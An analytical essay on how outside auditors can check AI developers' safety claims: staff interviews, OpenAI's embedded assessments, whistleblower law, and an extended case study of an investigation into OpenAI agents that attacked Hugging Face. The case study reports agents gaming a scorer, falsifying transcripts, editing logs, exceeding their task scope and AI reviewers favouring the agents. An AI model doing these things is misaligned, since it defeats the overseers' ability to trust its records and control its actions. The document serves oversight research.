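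Interviews would have helped only if the auditor spoke to the right people. KPMG spoke to representatives of two of the partner firms, and their description of the business essentially matched what KPMG had already heard. But a whistleblower had told the *Financial Times* that the revenues of Wirecard's Dubai subsidiary never passed through its bank accounts. An auditor who met only the witnesses Wirecard offered would have heard the false story again and might have mistaken it for independent confirmation.

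Most of an AI developer's safety records are held only by the developer, so an auditor cannot confirm them with an outside party. Forging several internal records that agree with each other takes effort, but Wirecard's forgers apparently managed it. An auditor who suspected forgery would have to rely on private interviews with staff the company had not picked, or on technical evidence that nobody had changed the files.

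Interviews are more promising when the company controls which records the auditor sees. By late 2015, people at Facebook knew about the breach. If PwC had asked the staff who dealt with outside apps whether any app had misused data, they would have had to disclose it, refuse to answer or lie. Getting confirmation from outside the company would have been harder, because PwC would have needed to know whom to ask. Most of the affected users did not know that their data had been taken, and Cambridge Analytica had little reason to volunteer it. The sampling that the FTC now requires can find a breach that nobody has mentioned, if the assessor picks the apps to examine.

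Interviews and outside confirmation would not have solved the problem in Gujarat. Auditors there could already enter the plant, talk to its managers and take samples from its chimney, but they had little reason to report what they found. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers beforehand that the audit reports were unreliable, so interviews by someone else could reveal the general problem but not which plants were over the limit. Identifying those plants took a second measurement by people the plants had not hired.

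An auditor can remain honest even when the company it audits is paying. Wirecard commissioned KPMG, and KPMG still refused to vouch for Wirecard's revenue. It helped that KPMG reported to the supervisory board rather than to the managers whose figures were in doubt. An AI developer could also have its auditor report to the board, although a board that wanted a favourable result could still choose a lenient firm.

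Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers and to work under standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Under the plans announced so far, the six companies that have agreed to hire an auditor would still choose their own.

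Under a closer copy of the Gujarat reform, developers would pay into a common fund, auditors would be chosen at random, and a second evaluator would repeat a sample of each auditor's tests. This would require more qualified auditors than AI has now. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms were working at the Gujarat plants, whereas METR carried out most of the published outside reviews of frontier developers that relied on internal evidence.

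## What do interviews add, and why do AI company staff not always give them?

Interviews might have exposed the problem at Facebook, because some staff already knew about the breach. Similarly, if an AI developer's records are misleading, an employee may be the only person who can tell the auditor.

### What an auditor learns by asking

An auditor can request only records that they know or guess exist. Suppose an engineer who worked on the release tells the imaginary developer's auditor that the team argued about one test result in a chat channel set up for the launch. The auditor can now ask for that channel by name, and the company must hand it over or refuse. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, on why outside researchers need to interview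 employees: "They help you find your blind spots. They tell you what you're missing."

In interviews, staff can also explain records they wrote for colleagues who already knew the background. In a table of dangerous-capability tests, "passed" could mean that the model stayed below the danger threshold, that it succeeded at the dangerous task, or that the test ran without crashing. Nine days could be missing from a log because of a holiday, a fault or a deletion. An engineer can often answer such questions in a minute, and the auditor can then check the explanation against other records.

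Some practices never appear in documents. In 2024, members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush through a new testing protocol so that GPT-4 Omni could launch in May, according to three people who spoke to reporters anonymously for fear of retaliation. One of them said, in a report carried by the Sun Journal, that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A checklist for that release could have recorded every test accurately without showing an auditor that staff felt pressured.

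Finally, an interviewer can follow up immediately, whereas METR needed several rounds of messages to settle some of its questions to Anthropic. An interviewer can also ask for details that are hard to supply from a policy document. For example, an interviewee could simply say yes when asked whether test results affect releases, but would have to give a date and a name, which the auditor can look up, when asked when a test result last delayed a release and who decided. Auditors can also check answers by asking two people the same question separately, as long as the two have not agreed on an answer beforehand.

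### How far to believe the answers

People are only slightly better than chance at telling when someone is lying, though many interviewers think they can do it. In 2006, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 studies in which more than 24,000 participants judged whether people were lying, without special aids or training. The participants were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly identified 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because people tend to believe what they hear.

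These figures show that an auditor should infer little from a witness's manner. If 800 of 1,000 witnesses were truthful, an auditor with average skill would believe 488 of them and 106 of the 200 liars. Of the witnesses the auditor believed, 82% would be truthful, barely more than the 80% among all witnesses. The auditor would disbelieve 406 witnesses, and 312 of them, more than three-quarters, would be telling the truth. Trusting a hunch that a witness is lying would therefore do more harm than ignoring it.

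Interviewers are much better at spotting lies when they have evidence to compare with the answers. In a 2006 experiment by Maria Hartwig and colleagues, police trainees questioned mock suspects, some of whom were lying. Trainees who had learned to hold back the evidence, ask about the events it concerned, and then compare the two judged correctly 85% of the time, against 56% for the others. An auditor could do the same with the release checklist. If an access log shows that the manager had the test results open for two minutes, the auditor should first ask how the manager went through them, and bring up the log afterwards. The crimes were staged for a laboratory study, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the method requires both a witness and a record, so it can't be used in a document-only audit.

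Honest witnesses can also be wrong. In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), an investor sued a bank over advice given years earlier, and the English judge, George Leggatt, explained why he distrusted memories of old conversations. He argued that people rewrite their memories each time they recall them, and that a lawsuit makes this worse. Witnesses usually have a stake in one side, and they prepare by reading documents, including some they never saw at the time, and by going over witness statements drafted by lawyers. He concluded that a judge in a commercial case should rely little, if at all, on what witnesses recall of meetings, and should work from the documents and from known or probable facts.

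Leggatt still valued questioning, mainly as a way to test the documents and to learn about a witness's motives and working practices, which is close to what an auditor wants from an engineer. In *Kogan v Martin* (2019), the Court of Appeal cautioned that his remarks were not a rule, and that judges must weigh all the evidence, including what witnesses say.

His argument also depends on good records. The parties to a large bank deal write nearly everything down, but a developer's staff might decide what to do about a test result in a conversation that nobody records. A participant's memory of that conversation, though fallible, is better than nothing. The auditor can reduce the risk of error by asking early, before the witness has reread the file, and by treating the answer as a lead to check.

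### Interviews that readers cannot check

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A committee of two new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened.

WilmerHale had access that most auditors of AI companies lack. According to OpenAI, the firm held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers and other witnesses, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that the board had acted within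 its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Readers of the summary could not tell what conduct the firm had considered, which witnesses had disagreed, or how it had chosen between their accounts. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, responded publicly that, as they had told the investigators, deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable. They named nobody, but their statement suggests the interviews contained criticism that the summary did not mention. The firm may have weighed that criticism carefully and had good reasons to discount it.

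The Hillsborough panel interviewed no sworn witnesses, but it put its documents online, where anyone can compare two versions of a police officer's statement. WilmerHale interviewed the people involved, but outsiders have only its client's account of the findings. The interviews probably made WilmerHale's conclusions more reliable, but they did little for outside readers, who have to trust the firm, the committee that hired it and the company that wrote the summary.

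Witnesses speak more freely when they know that colleagues will not read what they said, and a company that publishes part of a lawyer's report may lose the right to keep the rest confidential in court. These are reasons to keep interview notes private, but they do not explain why a summary could not include, without names, the points on which witnesses disagreed.

### From a pledge to an agreement

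The public promises of access to staff date from September 2026. After researchers left Anthropic and voiced concerns about the dangers of AI, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. On 12 September, soon after reports on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

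CNBC (2026) reported that the Accenture staff Anthropic chose as its first evaluators came from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. By then, METR was already working inside Anthropic on its November assessment.

OpenAI had tried something similar before the pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and the OpenAI devices they used never left the premises.

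On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (which builds tools for studying how models behave) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). A passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* promises them some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work". The terms differ a good deal between the four.

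| Assessor | Time and people | What it will examine | Access to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Authorised staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names |
| METR | Not stated | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope | None listed in OpenAI's description of the assessment |
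| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved, to provide context |
| Goodfire | Not stated | Training runs, by analysing the inside of the models | Not specified; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings |

METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment and, according to the newsletter thezvi, asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

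Apollo Research has been the most open about its access to people. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its terms as "scoped rules of access". Apollo's staff may discuss confidential matters only with authorised OpenAI employees, and formal conversations must be recorded. If any other employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. They cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently.

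A log of formal conversations protects both sides against later disputes about who said what. The requirement to involve OpenAI in unplanned conversations is a greater obstacle, because an auditor needs those most. An employee who wants to report something awkward has probably not put their own name forward, and would have to accept the company knowing about the meeting.

Von Arx pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, and she thought only two could really talk to employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

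OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. How much the list restricts assessors will depend on how often OpenAI agrees to these requests. Transluce plans to report which of its own requests OpenAI approved or declined.

None of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the question an auditor would ask first. They are mostly evaluations of models and of tests, under the distinction that Brundage and colleagues draw. An evaluator of a training run can do a great deal with logs and saved versions of the model, so limits on meeting staff may hinder METR or Goodfire fairly little. The same limits would hamper an auditor trying to learn whether a manager could really have stopped a release. The closest OpenAI has come to that subject is a follow-up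 it plans with Transluce in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions.

### A dispute over scope

The agreement with Apollo led to a public argument within three weeks. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", as worded in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and staff,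 and that Apollo could ask for more.

Both descriptions could be accurate, since the largest training run is also one part of one model's training. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused. Whether the material is adequate depends on the four claims Apollo agreed to assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence from one training run bears mainly on the first. Assessing the claim about internal use requires records of what OpenAI's staff have done with the models, and probably conversations with the people who investigated anything odd. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

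The evaluators have little leverage in such disputes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the companies "have all the bargaining power". According to the same report, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days with an OpenAI model and got four, although an industry standard suggests that at least 20 are often necessary. Interviews are easy to drop from such a short schedule.

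### Why it matters who picks the witnesses

The choice of interviewees can greatly affect whether an auditor learns of a problem. Suppose 60 people worked on a release, 3 of them know of a serious problem, and each would mention it if asked. An auditor who interviews 10 people at random has a 43% chance of reaching at least one of the three. Interviewing 20 raises that to 71%. If the company chooses the interviewees and leaves out those three, the chance is zero, even if everyone interviewed is honest.

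Records can improve these odds with less work than extra interviews. If the test logs name 15 people who handled the results, including the three, an auditor who picks 10 of the 15 at random has a 98% chance of interviewing at least one of the three. Apollo could use its right to suggest names in this way, provided its staff can see enough records to know whom to suggest and OpenAI accepts the suggestions. An auditor who has only a company's finished report does not have such a list.

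The example assumes that all three would speak up. If each had only a 50% chance of speaking up, perhaps because they feared for their jobs, the 98% would fall to about 71%. So choosing witnesses freely helps an auditor only if those witnesses feel able to answer.

### Three dismissals in October

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated "our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and thezvi reported that all three dismissed employees had been closely involved with that investigation.

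Both accounts could be true. Someone who told an evaluator more than the company had approved may well have broken a rule on handling information and also lost their job over contact with evaluators. An outsider would need to know which information they shared, whether the evaluators were entitled to it, and whether OpenAI has treated similar breaches the same way when no evaluator was involved. Nobody has published records that could answer these questions, so the public has only testimony from two sides, each with something at stake.

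Balesni wrote afterwards that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to the three and to third parties. OpenAI disputed this, and said that it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. Balesni's account is second-hand and comes from someone with a grievance, but current employees could hardly confirm it in public if it were true. An evaluator could test it by interviewing a sample of staff in private, but Apollo would have to tell OpenAI before talking at any length with employees who are not on its list.

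Even if all three dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from talking to assessors. An employee who does not know exactly what the three did wrong cannot tell how close an ordinary conversation with an assessor would come to breaking the rules, so it is safer to say less. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), written by a campaigner who helps AI whistleblowers, treats the dismissals as evidence against letting the industry regulate itself, but the public facts about the three cases are not enough to support that conclusion. Whatever the truth about those cases, a company could reduce the uncertainty by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with assessors.

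The three former employees also criticised the November agreements. Balesni said that in his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given Altman's promise. Korbak called that promise "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI had announced the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which requires only an independent auditor or evaluator.

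In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, reports Aschenbrenner as saying that the allegation came from a search of all his communications, and that the company had also objected to his discussing policy with outsiders. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised while he worked there did not lead to his departure. In this case too, outsiders have statements but no internal records to check them against.

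### What contracts and laws let staff say

Employees of AI companies sign confidentiality agreements, and so do the outsiders who assess them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) printed extracts from its contracts with assessors. The confidentiality terms cover any information about the company's business, technology or research that an assessor gets access to during the work, which would include what staff say in conversation. The contracts also make their own terms confidential. The 2026 pilot is more open in this respect, because OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the pilot's conditions and limits.

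Non-disparagement terms go further than confidentiality terms because they forbid criticism even when it reveals no secrets. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign such terms or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised, said it had never taken back anyone's equity, and released most former employees from the terms. If an auditor had contacted those people a year earlier, they might have declined an interview without explaining why.

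OpenAI has since published its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which has a section on AI safety concerns and counts retaliation as misconduct. The company also runs a telephone line for anonymous reports, and states that employees have the right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, judged the policy the most comprehensive public commitment by any frontier developer at the time. It noted that Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its safety framework, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had yet to publish theirs.

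California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, gives some of these promises legal force. Since January 2026 it has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, and from making contracts that stop them from reporting it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accepts the act's definition. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal,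 the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53 was written for whistleblowers, and it gives much less protection to witnesses in an audit. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who saw a colleague skip a test may not be covered. It protects reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but an auditor hired by the company is none of these. Most of what an auditor wants to know, such as how long a manager usually spends on a checklist, also falls below the level of danger the act requires.

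The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would apply nationwide and cover contractors as well as employees. It would protect people who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, and nobody could sign away these rights in an employment contract. But the protected reports would again go to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or the employer.

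Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have the government license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026. OpenAI has expressed support for the licensing provision, and California's governor signed two bills on such organisations in September. Licensing would give auditors a recognised legal position, and legislators could then add them to the list of people whom staff may safely tell. That would help staff who have no wrongdoing to report and only want to answer an auditor's question.

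### The companies' reasons for limits

Developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. A conversation is harder to control than a file, because nobody can redact what an evaluator has heard. Evaluators and developers can also be close. The same few people move between them, and The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before calling in its researchers as assessors. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address the worry about leaks more directly than restricting whom assessors may meet.

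Security is a second reason. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the need to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Security is a strong reason to restrict access to Slack, where a stolen password could expose years of messages on every subject. It is a much weaker reason to refuse an in-person interview, in which the assessor learns only what one employee chooses to say.

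Few employees would want an outsider reading messages about their health, their pay or a quarrel with a colleague, and a list of approved interviewees can protect junior staff from unwelcome questions. Mother Jones objected that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on so much of what the assessors examine. A right to decline interviews protects employees' privacy better than the employer's power to prevent them. It would also let the auditor report how many people declined.

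Lawyers also worry that frank answers will help people who sue the company, and OpenAI faces that risk now. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in the week of its announcement, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company facing such a lawsuit has good reason to limit who speaks to outsiders, even though the public has an unusually strong interest in hearing from its staff.

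These reasons justify some limits better than others. A developer can reasonably stop an assessor from discussing an unreleased training method with any available engineer. Choosing who answers questions about whether a manager read the test results, or whether anyone has ever stopped a release, seems less likely to protect a secret. Homewood and colleagues rated documents about process as the least confidential of a developer's records, and conversations about process should be no more sensitive. A developer could therefore keep its list of approved staff for technical subjects and let the auditor choose whom to ask about everything else.

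## What if AI systems wrote or altered the records?

An auditor who may question anyone at a company can still find that nobody saw what happened. AI developers increasingly leave AI agents to run experiments, write code and summarise results with little supervision. The agent is the closest witness to that work, and it also produces much of the record. Suppose an agent at the imaginary developer had run the dangerous-capability tests, and the departed manager had signed the checklist after reading the agent's summary. Even if the auditor found the manager and got a frank interview, the manager could describe only the summary.

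The attack on Hugging Face left investigators in a similar position. OpenAI dated the main break-in to 11–13 July 2026 but did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. Outside investigators had to work out what happened largely from the agents' logs, some of which the agents had falsified.

### Six days with the transcripts

OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. Some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have not been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board that other agents had set up inside an internal software service. METR estimated that about 700 went on to join the attack.

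Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But their reasoning showed that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. This gave them a motive to falsify their own records. Much of their joint effort went into finding ways to fool the scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how it worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not running any such check.

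The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in free use of its models for the analysis. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had not known about the attack as it happened, so the researchers could explain the records but had not witnessed the events.

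An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the attacking agents, and the investigators could not use it. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers had no access either. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out re-performance. Putting the model in the same situation many times could have shown how often it joined the attack. Questioning a fresh copy would have revealed little, because it would not remember the attack.

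### False entries in the transcripts

METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Some transcripts showed a different command from the one that ran, and others showed output that the command had not produced. All the cases METR found were small tests and obvious to anyone who looked, because the output was typically a nonsense word that the command could not have printed. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%.

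The investigators learned of the false entries only on their third visit. An earlier search for deception had missed them, and the search that found the 96 cases missed several others. METR could not rule out subtler falsification, since a good enough forgery would leave no trace in the transcript. It thought this unlikely because it found only crude attempts and would have expected some of middling quality too. That inference is fair for agents that were learning as they went and telling each other about their breakthroughs, but it would be weaker for a model that already knew how to forge a log.

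Some agents also tried to erase evidence that they had seen an answer they were not supposed to have. They edited the logs they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts METR read, which a separate system had recorded.

OpenAI reported that it had observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none had affected the logs its graders or monitors use. Yet METR found false output in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use a different copy of the logs. METR could not address the difference because the two organisations published on the same day and it had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand.

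### Checking one record against another

OpenAI attested that it had redacted nothing from the transcripts, and METR saw no sign of redaction. But the set of transcripts could still be incomplete. OpenAI first supplied about 80 and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and matched 25% to an agent.

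The investigators reported this gap in their second draft. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators already had some of these. They took another 100 random messages and used the larger set to find the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely author of six more. Because one message in the sample remained untraced, up to about 5% of all messages could have come from agents outside the set. Many transcripts also lacked part of an agent's activity, so METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

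The test worked because the same events were recorded in two places. The investigators could compare the transcripts with a separate total from the message board, though the board could not reveal agents that had never used it.

| Weakness in the records | How the investigators checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts gave no times for individual actions | Found moments when an agent had received the time from another computer, and estimated the rest from those | Half of about 139,000 test estimates were within about 12 seconds, though a few were hours out |
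| Their method of estimating times could itself be wrong | Asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions | Estimates were within a few minutes |
| Agents could have edited or deleted messages on the board | Searched transcripts for attempts | Found attempts but no successes |
| Agents could have communicated elsewhere | Searched transcripts for other channels | Found several, which probably carried a small minority of the messages |

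The check on edited messages has a gap. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it, and METR had no transcripts from those last days. METR thought agents were unlikely to have changed the board in any way that mattered, partly because they had little reason to, but could not rule this out.

The agents also had trouble telling who had written what. On 13 July one of them admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name. Some agents then began adding cryptographic signatures, which let readers confirm that a series of messages came from the same author. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted the keys needed to check their signatures. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

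### Using AI to read the evidence

Semafor put the combined length of the transcripts at roughly 10,000 typical novels. The three investigators could not read that much in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading and pick out passages for them to inspect. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attackers.

METR reported that the AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

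The AI readers also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as a harmless diagnostic test. The AI reader's write-up did not make clear that this description was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the write-up may have overstated how serious the behaviour was, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

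METR found no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis but was not confident it would have noticed one. Critics thought using a model to investigate copies of itself would be unacceptable if models were really colluding. A model that had helped other agents cheat could plausibly protect them, and the bias METR found was in that direction. The bias could also arise without intent to protect anyone, because a reader who sees events only through one party's reasoning can easily come to share that party's view.

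An auditor can measure how much an AI reader misses by hiding transcripts with known false entries among the real ones and counting how many the reader finds. Another method is to have two different models search separately. Suppose one flags 90 transcripts and the other flags 80, with 60 on both lists. The second model found two-thirds of the first model's 90. If it finds two-thirds of all transcripts with false entries, there are about 120, and the two models together found 110 of them. The true number would be higher if both models tend to miss the same cases, so it helps to use models from different developers.

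### What the terms left out

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had earlier proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. Three of METR's earlier questions were out of scope: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The agreed period began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI had replaced the software service on 6 July, and attested that this erased the earlier messages.

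OpenAI's own report starts in April, when agents first left a file in the service. It describes agents using a message board from May and gaining administrator access on 26 June. The next day a security tool raised an alarm, and staff linked it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using a message board. OpenAI reported that on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test. The company accepted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

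An auditor would want to know what the on-call staff saw on 27 June, whom they told, and who could have overruled them. OpenAI wrote that the significance of the agents' messages "was not apparent" to the leaders responsible at the time, but only those leaders can say what they were told. The staff were presumably available to interview, but the terms excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident. The public therefore has only the company's account of the human decisions.

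Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. METR filled part of this gap by reporting that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned them that they would fail otherwise, which makes it harder to argue that the agents misunderstood the task.

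OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. Among other things, it removed details of how it had trained the research model. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR paraphrased others. METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can see where most of the important gaps are, but must trust METR that the paraphrases are fair.

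Critics argued these terms were too restrictive for the investigation to count as independent. They wanted it to cover the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, objected to the company's power to redact, and noted that METR's future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Some wanted a law giving investigators powers like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

METR acknowledged that it had been aware a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stood by its conclusions, and praised OpenAI for sharing more data when asked and for bringing in outsiders before finishing its own investigation. The critics are right that the terms excluded some of the most important questions. But if METR had refused those terms, the public would have had only OpenAI's assurance that the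 tampering never reached the logs that mattered.

### Written reasoning as testimony

The investigators at OpenAI had a written record of the agents' reasoning as they worked, whereas the Senate staff who studied the CIA struggled to establish what officials had been thinking. One agent noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task and gave its reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR also had AI readers classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They marked 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help other agents or the group, with some agents having several motives. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

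Some of the reasons courts trust certain records apply here. The agents wrote their reasoning at the time, and much of it would have counted against them if the scorer had read it. They also seem not to have expected the scorer to read it. METR searched for agents planning to falsify their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, even though many planned to falsify their actions. METR was unsure why, but one possible explanation is that OpenAI tries to avoid the kind of training pressure on written reasoning that METR had asked Anthropic about in 2025.

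Visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute also said that no other method can yet fully replace reading visible reasoning.

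An auditor can still give weight to an agent's written admission that it is cheating, because an agent rarely has a reason to make this up. The absence of an admission has become weaker evidence that the agent did nothing wrong. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent was trying to deceive people. If a deceptive agent would reveal this in its reasoning 90% of the time, finding no sign of it lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would do so only 40% of the time, the chance falls only to about 6%.

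METR's searches found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks. That finding depends on the agents having written such plans down and on GPT-5.6 Sol having pointed them out. The searches also found three to six agents that considered alerting a person to what was happening, but none did. The auditor relies less on the agents' reasoning to establish that no agent raised an alert, because anyone who had received a warning could have said so.

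Written reasoning can also be hard to understand. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the effort to fool the scorer. A cooperative human witness could have explained this quickly.

### Records from outside the agents' logs

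The strongest corroboration that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack came from Hugging Face. It announced a break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it was involved. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had left in an outside storage account. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. The two companies had found the same traces in different records before they compared them.

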